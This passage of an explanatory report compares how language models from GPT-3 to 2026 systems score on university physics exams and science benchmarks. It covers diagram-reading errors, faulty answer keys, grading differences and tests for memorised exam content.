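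Written working also lets a model store intermediate results. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in the running-total task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100 in a single answer, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed over 2,100. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time at that length, its error rate was about one step in 3,000. Reasoning models were also no longer affected by earlier mistakes.

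Prompting a model to reason helps less than training it to reason. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 33 thermodynamics questions with 17 different prompts, and average scores ranged from 36% to 54%. Several prompts that asked for structured reasoning did no better than a plain request for an answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 88% on the same questions with a plain prompt.

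Some mistakes recur every time a model attempts a problem, so neither more attempts nor a majority vote would help. Kaiserslautern's Problem 12 concerns a gas that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The familiar temperature formula for such a gas applies only if the process is reversible, meaning it happens without friction or other losses. The problem doesn't say the process is reversible, but all five models assumed it was in all three runs.

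Loubet and colleagues then gave Problem 12 to o1-preview, which scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 out of 4.5. The second answer was the first correct solution by any model, but the average was only 59%. So in September 2024 a reasoning model could sometimes, but not reliably, avoid a mistake that every earlier model had made.

The estimate from pⁿ can also be too low when steps depend on the same idea. If ten steps all depend on one idea and a model applies that idea correctly nine times out of ten, it may get all ten right 90% of the time, rather than the 35% the formula gives. The formula explains well why results on long problems can improve suddenly, but it's much less reliable for predicting a particular score.

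### Directions and diagrams

Two of UCL's electromagnetism questions, each worth 11 marks, show models losing marks for reasons other than calculation. Question 4 involves calculating magnetic flux and ends by asking which way the induced current flows. Donaldson and colleagues found that nearly every model in the first round, from GPT-4o to o3-mini-high, scored exactly 10 out of 11 in all three runs, getting the calculation right but the direction wrong.

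A current in a loop can flow in only two directions, so random guessing would have earned that mark about half the time. The models did much worse, which means they were making the same systematic mistake, as on Problem 12. Donaldson and colleagues think that rotation and handedness are hard to represent in text, and that the models defaulted to a common pattern from their training data. The models of late 2025 sometimes got the direction right.

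Question 5 requires reading a circuit diagram. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each earned only four or five of the 33 marks available over three runs. They put resistors on the wrong branches or invented junctions, then applied the correct laws to the circuit they had misread. This question accounts for about half the marks o1 lost in electromagnetism. The first set had five other questions with figures, but a model could solve all of them from the text, so the scores largely didn't reflect how badly the models read diagrams.

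The later test, whose 15 questions all depended on a diagram, included a new version of the same circuit problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved it perfectly in every run. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out parts of the circuit correctly but still made small errors in how the parts connected.

One mechanics question in that test includes a diagram of a horizontal force on an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, which is the more common arrangement in textbooks. On a 30-degree slope, a horizontal push has 87% of its strength along the surface and 50% into it, so this misreading makes the equations wrong both along the slope and perpendicular to it. Reading the diagram is usually the first step of a solution, so a mistake there can lose nearly all the later marks. The two newest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, lost hardly any marks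 in mechanics.

### What the models of 2025 still got wrong

The model o3-mini, released in January 2025, failed few text-only problems in introductory physics. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, gave it 408 such problems from the first volume of Halliday and Resnick's textbook, five times each. It got 94% of them right in all five runs. It solved every problem in eight of the 20 chapters, mostly ones on mechanics, but only 22 of 29 in the second chapter on waves.

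One of its mistakes was about direction, although the problem had no diagram. A particle moves anticlockwise in a circle at constant speed, and its acceleration is measured twice, three seconds apart. The directions of the two accelerations show that the particle has covered three quarters of the circle, which gives a radius of about 2.9 metres. The model considered only a quarter turn, which triples the time for a full circle and makes the radius nine times as large. o3-mini also made an arithmetic error, giving the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ as 578,000 instead of about 18 million.

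By April 2025, the differences between topics had mostly disappeared. In Bralin and Rebello's larger test, which covered both volumes of the book, o4-mini's accuracy ranged from 87% in optics and electromagnetic waves to 93% in thermodynamics, with uncertainties of about six points. On text-only problems from the second waves chapter, o4-mini averaged 90%. That isn't directly comparable with o3-mini's 76% in the earlier study, which counted a problem as solved only if all five answers were right. Accuracy still fell with difficulty, from 94% on easy problems to 84% on hard ones.

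Images made a bigger difference, most of all in the first waves chapter, where o4-mini got 93% on text-only problems and 17% on problems with images. Only seven problems in that chapter had images.

Geißler and colleagues tested 19 models in 2025 on 50 multiple-choice questions in undergraduate thermodynamics, including the 33 text-only questions they had used to compare prompts. The highest overall score was 82%, by o3. The other 17 questions required reading a diagram, and the average score on those was 32%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The exception was o3, which scored 76%, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, scored 6%, well below chance, presumably because it repeatedly chose the same plausible wrong answers. Most models could identify axes and the shapes of curves but had trouble connecting them with the physics,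 such as recognizing that the area under a pressure–volume curve represents work.

Irreversible processes were the other weak point, as they had been in Kaiserslautern. In one question, a gas is compressed to half its volume within a millisecond. A slow, reversible compression without heat exchange would raise the temperature by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. A sudden compression turns some of the work into extra heat, so the factor must be higher. Many models applied the reversible formula despite the explicit time limit. The strongest models increasingly recognised 1.59 as a minimum.

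Guo, Opara and Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 on 360 circuit problems from one textbook. GPT-5 earned full marks on 91% of the problems without images and 75% of those with circuit diagrams. Gemini matched GPT-5 on the problems without images but earned full marks on only 66% of those with diagrams. Many of the failures were small, and GPT-5 still averaged 3.78 out of 4 for procedure, formulas and calculations on the problems with diagrams. A single person rated each answer, so differences of a few points may reflect that rater's habits.

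*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on harder questions. It used 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering from the 2024 and 2025 exams, and tested the models in both Persian and English in October 2025. GPT-5 got 79.9% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored just over 71%.

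The table compares the best OpenAI model in each study on questions with and without figures. o3's text-only score is calculated from its other two scores.

| Test | Model and release date | Text only | With figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory physics textbook | o4-mini, April 2025 | 96% | 79% |
| Undergraduate thermodynamics | o3, April 2025 | about 85% | 76% |
| Circuit textbook (share with full marks) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 91% | 75% |
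| Iranian doctoral entrance exams | GPT-5, August 2025 | 84% | 73% |

The gaps run from about 9 to 17 points, but the questions with figures may also be harder in other ways. None of the four studies tested models on the same questions both with a figure and with a complete description in its place, which would separate the two effects.

Nearly half of GPT-5's wrong answers in the Iranian exams were to text-only questions, and it would have scored only about 84% overall even if it had done as well on questions with figures as on text-only ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost matched it on text-only questions, with 83%, but scored 54% on those with figures. Claude and Grok seemed weak in electrical engineering until Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad accounted for figures, which appeared in 61% of that subject's questions, compared with 23% in computer engineering.

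GPT-5 also chose the same option in both languages for only 83% of questions. Each model answered each question once per language, so some of the differences could be variation between runs. The researchers used the models through the search service Perplexity and left web retrieval on, and the exams were already public. The models may have looked up some answers, so their scores could have been lower without web access.

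### Circuit problems and course questions in 2026

The most recent large test, *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026), came out in August and contains 1,000 problems with circuit diagrams from 27 university textbooks and solution collections. A model got credit for a problem only if every requested quantity was right, including signs and units. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 84.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3%. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6, each scored about 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, scored 64.4%.

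Yang and colleagues sorted the problems by how many dependent steps they required. Their results only partly support their conclusion that problems with many steps remain a bottleneck.

| Model | Direct | Multi-step | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | 88.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 87.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.0% | 89.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.9% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
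| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 69.5% | 59.0% |

All nine models in the test did better on multi-step problems than on either long or direct ones. Four of them, including Gemini, Qwen3.5 and Kimi in the table, did worse on direct problems than on long ones. If errors simply accumulated with each step, direct problems would be the easiest, so something else must make them difficult, perhaps the diagrams or the form of the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-point drop from multi-step to long problems is probably too large to be chance, but Kimi's drop of under three points could be.

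Some mistakes came at the very end of a solution. In one example, a model answered with an intermediate result, a current of 1 ampere, instead of the 3 amperes flowing down a shared branch. In another, it left out a factor of one-half and got 25 watts instead of 12.5. In a third, it gave three results but never reached the last one. A marker who gave partial credit would probably have awarded many of the marks for such answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol would likely score above 84.8% in an ordinary exam. An answer also counts as wrong if the language models judging it can't reach a majority.

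The gap between models' scores on easy and hard text questions has been shrinking. GPT-4 scored 38 points lower on EPFL's hardest bachelor's questions than on the easiest. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on assignment questions from two courses. In Python, accuracy was close to 100% at every level of difficulty. In game theory, it was close to 100% on easy questions, and more capable models did clearly better on medium and hard ones but still made some errors.

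The trouble with diagrams may not be permanent. Scores on UCL's circuit question rose from four or five marks out of 33 to full marks on its successor within about a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were given different circuit problems and marked differently, so their scores can't show whether the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Giving those models the Iranian exams, with web access switched off, would show how much of the 11-point difference between GPT-5's text and figure scores remains.

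## Benchmarks and scores published by developers

Marking a model's exam scripts by hand takes so long that most of the studies above cover only a few models. A benchmark has fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule, so a developer can run it on a new model and publish the score in the launch announcement. Forecasters like benchmarks because this has produced a long series of dated scores from all the large developers. But most benchmark questions are multiple choice or have one short answer, a correct method earns nothing if the answer is wrong, and no class of students sits the same paper under the same rules.

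### The exams in the GPT-4 report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model with GPT-3.5 on more than 30 exams written for people, none of them from university courses. The closest are the American admission tests for graduate school (GRE) and law school (LSAT), the licensing exam for lawyers, and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which school pupils take to earn university credit. This selection shows each score with its percentile among human candidates.

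| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Chemistry (out of 5) | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
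| AP Physics 2 (out of 5) | 3 (30th–66th) | 4 (66th–84th) |
| AP Statistics (out of 5) | 3 (40th–63rd) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

OpenAI estimated GPT-4's percentiles by looking up each score in the latest available distribution for human test-takers. AP exams have only five grades, so their percentiles are wide ranges. The 90th percentile on the bar exam is the least reliable figure, because it depends heavily on which candidates GPT-4 is compared with.

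The GRE scores are easier to compare with university marks. OpenAI calculated them as 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers, so GPT-3.5 got 42.5% of the quantitative questions right and GPT-4 got 82.5%. That gain of 40 percentage points is nearly four times the one at Durham. GPT-4 could read the images in the questions, while GPT-3.5 received only a meaningless file name in place of each image. Without images, GPT-4 scored 157, or 67.5%, so they account for 15 of the 40 points.

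OpenAI also gave the models more help than most university studies did. For multiple-choice sections, it included solved questions with explanations in the prompt. It also usually refined its method on one version of an exam before using another for the reported score. The questions came from published past papers and practice books, which might have been in the training data. The two exams in the table with no improvement, GRE Writing and AP English Literature, both depend on essays, which OpenAI paid outside graders to mark.

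### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

The same report gives scores on MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, which range from school to professional level and include college physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science. An invented question in the style of the college physics part is how the energy of an electron trapped in a one-dimensional box changes when the box becomes twice as wide. The energy is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so it falls to a quarter. Many of the MMLU questions in these college subjects take one step for someone who knows the formula.

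OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9% in 2020, and its three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 later scored 70.0%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. Epoch AI lists 93% for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

These MMLU scores are averages over all 57 subjects, and college-level science is a small part of the test. *UGPhysics* (2025) counts only 118 of MMLU's 548 physics questions as undergraduate level or above.

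GPQA is much harder. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they could search freely and spent over half an hour on average. Experts in the right field got 65%. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' 65% is for the full set, so it isn't directly comparable to a model's score on Diamond.

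An invented example shows why such a question can be hard to answer with a search engine. 1-methylcyclohexene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a seventh attached, reacts first with borane and hydrogen peroxide and then with an oxidising agent. How many different kinds of carbon atom does the product have? Borane puts the oxygen next to the carbon that carries the seventh atom, which makes the molecule asymmetrical, so all seven carbons are different. Someone who assumes the more common placement gets a symmetrical molecule and answers five. Textbooks cover each reaction, but the answer depends on working through both in order.

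GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. If it either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, it knew about 19% of the answers. Claude 3 Opus reached 50.4% in March 2024, according to Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*. About 20 months later, on 18 November 2025, the score tracker AI Stats lists 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which seems to be the first score above 90%.

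After that, the leading models' scores were close together. Six models released between December 2025 and April 2026 scored between 93.2% and 94.4% in the list accompanying There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. That range amounts to between two and three of the 198 questions, and is smaller than the standard error of a single score near 94%, which is about 1.7 points. The highest recent score is 96.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in a run Epoch AI started on 13 October 2026, according to LLM Reference.

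Most scores on GPQA Diamond come from the models' developers, who choose the test settings. In Keenable's series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% in February 2025, and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 79.6% three months later. Keenable warns that the settings changed between releases, which is a more likely explanation for the lower score than a weaker model. Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by running the tests itself with the same software for every model.

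### Undergraduate physics collections

GPQA's questions are at graduate level, so physics benchmarks drawn from undergraduate exercises are closer to a university exam. UGPhysics has 5,520 such problems, in English and Chinese, taken from exercise books in 13 subjects. It excludes problems that contain images or ask for proofs, estimates or explanations. It also splits multi-part problems into separate questions and supplies the information each one needs. This makes automatic marking possible, but it removes the long chains of linked questions on which early models lost most of their exam marks.

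One question concerns a particle that a spring pulls towards its resting point while friction slows it down. At a certain level of friction, r₀, the particle settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The task is to decide whether the particle could ever return to the resting point sooner with friction below r₀. The answer key gives "no", but the correct answer is "yes". With less friction, the particle can reach the resting point sooner, but it then overshoots and takes longer to settle.

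When the benchmark was released in February 2025, o1-mini scored highest of 31 models, with 49.8%, and GPT-4o scored 38.7%. The researchers generally limited answers to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words), which may have cut off some reasoning models' answers. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues at Yale tested newer models on a random sample of 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 78.3%. The Yale team replaced GPT-4o as the auxiliary judge with a stronger model, so a little of the rise could come from better marking.

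Physicists then reviewed the 22 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong in a separate run. They judged 18 of these questions faulty, including the one about the spring, and found only one genuine mistake by the model. On the 82 remaining questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%, Gemini 90.9% and Fable 87.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from second place to first, but the physicists had reviewed only questions on which that model lost marks. Faulty questions on which Gemini or Fable lost marks could still be in the set, so the new ranking may be unfair to them.

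PhysUniBench looks harder and has risen less. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PhysUniBench*, collected 3,304 undergraduate problems, each with a diagram. A typical problem might show a 2 kg block on a frictionless slope, tied over a pulley to a hanging 3 kg block, with the 30-degree angle marked only in the figure. The acceleration is (3 − 2 × sin 30°)/5 × 9.8, or 3.9 m/s². A model that takes the angle to be 60 degrees gets 2.5 and no credit. (The problem is invented.)

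Among the models available when the benchmark first appeared in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score on the open-ended questions in the paper's current version, at 42.7%. GPT-5 scored 51.6% on these questions, and GPT-5.2 scored 59.7%. However, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions, with 55.5% compared to 63.6%. Across both sets, GPT-5 scored about 56% and GPT-5.2 about 58%, so the overall score barely rose in the four months between the two releases.

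Wang and colleagues used an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to make the test harder, so GPT-5.2's 58% doesn't show what it would score in a physics degree. They had the older model answer every question 16 times and removed those it consistently got right. They turned the questions it never solved into multiple-choice ones, with its wrong answers as the other options. This process probably also raised the share of faulty questions, because no model can reliably match a wrong answer key.

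Scores also depend on which model marks the answers. When Wang and colleagues had two models judge the same answers by GPT-5.2, one gave 58.0% and the other 65.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice results also look unreliable. It scored between 24% and 30% at every level of difficulty, and its overall 26.9% was lower than the scores of two models that could not see the diagrams, although it was among the better models on the open-ended questions. A fault in how its chosen option was read would explain this better than a poor grasp of physics.

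| Benchmark | Early score | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Latest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | By March 2023 | By April 2025 | 93% (o3, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4) | March 2024 | November 2025 | 96.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) |
| UGPhysics | 49.8% (o1-mini, February 2025) | By September 2026 | September 2026, on corrected questions only | 86.5% uncorrected (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 92.1% corrected (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
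| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 42.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | GPT-5, released August 2025 | No model tested | 59.7% (GPT-5.2) |

### Was the step to GPT-5 smaller than the step to GPT-4?

Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both. It had to use different benchmarks for the two steps because GPT-5 had almost no room to improve on the tests that GPT-3 could do. For each step, it looked for benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and hard for the older model. Such tests leave plenty of room for large gains, so the comparison shows that progress continued but can't show precisely which step was bigger.

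For the second step, Epoch AI had to use scores from later versions of GPT-4 on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Those versions were probably better than the original, so Epoch AI treats the measured gains as a loose lower bound.

A simple example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that the log-odds of a score equal a language model's ability minus the test's difficulty, that each of four successive models is two units more able than the last, and that one of two tests is four units harder than the other.

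| Test | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Harder | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the gains on the easier test are 38, 38 and 10 points, which looks like a slowdown. On the harder test, they are about 2, 10 and 38 points, which looks like a sudden acceleration.

MMLU scores rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only 6.6 points from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, so the largest possible gain was 13.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose 54 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, so MMLU alone doesn't show most of the progress after 2023.

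Converting scores to log-odds reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. The two MMLU gains become 2.1 and 0.7, while the gain on GPQA Diamond is 3.1. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the difference. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%, and no scale can show further improvement.

Epoch AI also cites a measure without a ceiling. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. That length grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took 34 months and the second took 29, so the length doubled about every 6.6 months and then about every 6.2 months. This suggests a nearly constant pace, but the measure tests whether models can complete long tasks, not whether they can answer exam questions.

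### Harder replacements and Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared the maximum score on existing benchmarks, benchmark makers wrote harder questions, and scores on those have been rising too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index that month and replaced it with two tests, neither of them an exam. In one, models work from thousands of files on projects that would take a professional several weeks. In the other, models answer questions using long business documents and get credit only if they meet every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on this test, 33.2%. Artificial Analysis also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, to make it harder for developers to tune models to them.

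Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known attempt to keep testing models on academic questions. Specialists from many fields wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could already answer. The best models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

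One of its physics questions is about four stars. One observer sees the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4 as the second observer sees it. Motion changes the angles, but relativity keeps one relation intact here:

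(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)

The first factor is 1 and the last is 1 + √2/2, so the ratio is 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The answer key's algebra is right, but its last step has an arithmetic mistake.

HLE as a whole is not like a university exam, although a lecturer might set a question like that one. An exam samples what a course taught and includes routine questions so that weaker students can pass. HLE is not based on a course, gives no marks for method and covers too many specialities for any one student to do well. Its organisers also selected the questions for being too hard for models, so a low score is weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary ones.

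The Yale physicists also found many faulty questions in HLE. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on its 202 text-only physics questions. The reviewers examined 98 of the questions it got wrong and judged 86 of them faulty, for instance because the answer key was wrong or the question left out a necessary assumption. On the 116 questions that remained after excluding those 86, the model scored 78.7%.

That rise depends entirely on excluding those 86 questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. Of the 84 HLE questions that two reviewers checked, they disagreed on 24, and a third reviewer had to decide. If the reviewers mistook some hard questions for faulty ones, 78.7% is too high. Even so, 47.3% is probably much too low. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about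 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers are wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol made real mistakes. One particle physics question asked for the sum of three factors, 48, 16 and 128, which is 192. In all four attempts, the model found the factors correctly but added their reciprocals instead. A human marker would have given that answer most of the credit.

On CritPt, a collection of research-style physics challenges, the marking seems to matter even more than the questions. Artificial Analysis reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on all 70 challenges. The Yale team had no access to the official solutions, so it derived its own for 56 of the challenges. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 with their original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored about 66% overall, so the missing challenges can't explain the difference.

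### Have benchmark scores risen faster than exam marks?

In 2023 they had. By 2025 the order had reversed, at least in the few cases where similar models took both kinds of test.

| Models | Test | Marking | Older model | Newer model | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | MMLU | Automatic | 70.0% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GRE Quantitative | Automatic | 42.5% | 82.5% | 3.3 |
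| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Durham physics exams | By hand | 38.6% | 49.4% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | PhysUniBench, open-ended | Automatic | 31.2% | 59.7% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5-Thinking | ETH Zurich chemistry exam | By hand | 78.2% | 91.7% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 | UCL physics questions | By hand | 77.0% | 99.0% | 23 |

The early difference is consistent with the way errors accumulate in multi-step problems. GPT-4 still made mistakes too often to finish a long derivation, and the newer models make far fewer.

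Benchmarks that are not yet saturated tend to be those whose developers removed the easy questions, whereas lecturers keep easy questions in their exams. Donaldson and colleagues concluded that their two latest groups of models could solve the entire UCL set. PhysUniBench also gives no credit for nearly correct solutions, although scores rose by more points there than at UCL (28.5 against 22).

Scores rose at a broadly similar pace on university exams and on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 came close to 50% on Durham's exams with its March 2023 release, and o3 scored above 90% in Kaiserslautern in April 2025. Leading models passed 50% on GPQA Diamond in March 2024 and 90% in November 2025. The rise took roughly two years on the exams and 20 months on the benchmark, where it started a year later. The two exams were in different subjects, so the pace can't be compared more precisely.

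Better automatic marking could bring benchmarks closer to exams. At UCL, Gemini 3.0 Pro marked GPT-4o's solutions one at a time, and its marks accounted for nearly 85% of the variation in the human marks. A benchmark with a marker like that could include full derivations and give credit for each correct step, so a model that added reciprocals at the end would lose a mark or two instead of the whole question.

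## Do higher scores reflect better problem solving?

A model can get a higher mark than its predecessor without being better at solving problems. The exam may have been in its training data, or the model may have had a more lenient marker, a better prompt or more luck. Researchers can test each of these explanations.

### Exams the model may have seen

Newer models usually have more recent training data. If a university puts an exam online in 2024, the training data of a model trained in 2025 may include the exam and its solutions, while that of a model trained in 2023 can't. Some of the newer model's gain could then come from memorization rather than better problem solving.

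Suppose the newer model is no better than the older one but has memorised the answers to a random share m of the questions. It gets full marks on those and the older model's average on the rest, so its score is m + (1 − m) × old. Leakage would therefore explain the whole gain if m were (new − old)/(1 − old), which is the normalised gain.

| Comparison | Point gain | Share of questions that must have leaked |
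| --- | --- | --- |
| Durham physics exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 10.8 | 18% |
| EPFL questions, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 13.6 | 28% |
| ETH chemistry exam, GPT-4o to GPT-5-Thinking | 13.5 | 62% |
| Force Concept Inventory, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 43.3 | 87% |
| UCL physics questions, GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 | 22.0 | 96% |

Leakage could explain the modest gains of 2023 much more easily than the later ones. The calculation assumes that easy and hard questions leak equally often. If the leaked questions were exactly the ones that GPT-4o got wrong, questions worth 22% of the UCL marks would be enough to explain the gain.

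UCL's questions came from earlier research, so they could have been in the training data of the late-2025 models. But Donaldson and colleagues also wrote 15 new questions for their diagram test, and the models' scores on the new and older questions were similar. GPT-5.1 scored 95% on the new questions and 99% on the older ones, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 99% and 98%. A model that relied on memorized answers should have done much worse on the new questions. The thermodynamics exam is similar evidence, because o3 took it a few days after the students did.

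### Reworded and unpublished questions

Another test is to change a published question while keeping the physics the same. To take an invented example, a question about the forces between a lorry and a car in a collision could become one about two skaters of different weights pushing each other apart. The two forces are equal in both cases, but a model that has only memorised the first question may get the second one wrong.

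In *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, Reid and Galloway at the University of Edinburgh compared a model's scores on original and new versions of five text-only questions from the Force Concept Inventory, asking each one ten times. The model, apparently GPT-4o, scored 72% on the originals and 46% on the new versions. Each question counts for 20 percentage points, so a single new version that was harder than its original could account for most of the 26-point drop. Giving both versions to students would show whether they are equally difficult.

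Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, altered many more questions, though from professional rather than university exams. They gave 60 models 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams for software testers. These exams and their answers are online. Only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, passed all 30. For each of these two, the researchers picked questions it had answered correctly and altered them in six ways, producing 515 new versions, about 86 for each kind of change.

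| Change to the question | GPT-5, wrong answers | Gemini 3 Flash, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One irrelevant sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several irrelevant sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced, "none of the above" added | 12 | 8 |

GPT-5 got 93.6% of the altered questions right and Gemini 91.5%. Both had scored 100% on the original questions because of how the researchers chose them, so their scores fell by 6.4 and 8.5 points.

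These drops may overstate the effect of the changes. The models will have answered some of the chosen questions correctly by luck, and could get them wrong the next time even with the same wording. This applies especially to GPT-5, because the researchers couldn't switch off its randomness. They didn't ask the unaltered questions again as a control.

The last change in the table is the best test of memorisation, because it removes the option that a model might have memorised. GPT-5 still got about 86% of the questions changed this way right.

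Even at face value, the drop is too small to explain GPT-5's lead over older models. On the original questions, GPT-5 scored about 84% and GPT-4 Turbo 73%. If GPT-5 lost 6.4% of its correct answers and GPT-4 Turbo lost none, GPT-5 would still lead by about six points.

A safer method is to use questions that no model can have seen. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks from different frames of reference, such as a falling lift. The questions and answers had never been online. The study asked each question 30 times between December 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2 85–86% with reasoning switched on. The 267 first-year physics students who took the test in Trento, Italy, averaged 62%.

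GPT-5.2 also scored 86% in Edinburgh on the Force Concept Inventory, which has been in print since 1992. The two tests may not be equally hard, but the scores don't suggest that GPT-5.2 benefited much from training on the older one. The physics in the new test is standard textbook material, so a model could still have learned the methods from its training data, as students learn them from a course.

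Faulty answer keys offer another way to check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised a key would repeat its mistakes. All 60 models in the software-testing study got the same 15 questions wrong, although the official answers were online. One question asked for a typical input device for games, and the official answer was a touch screen rather than a joystick. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers also differed from many faulty keys in the physics collections that the Yale team checked. This is only weak evidence, because the Yale reviewers looked only at answers marked wrong and would have missed any faulty keys that the model repeated.

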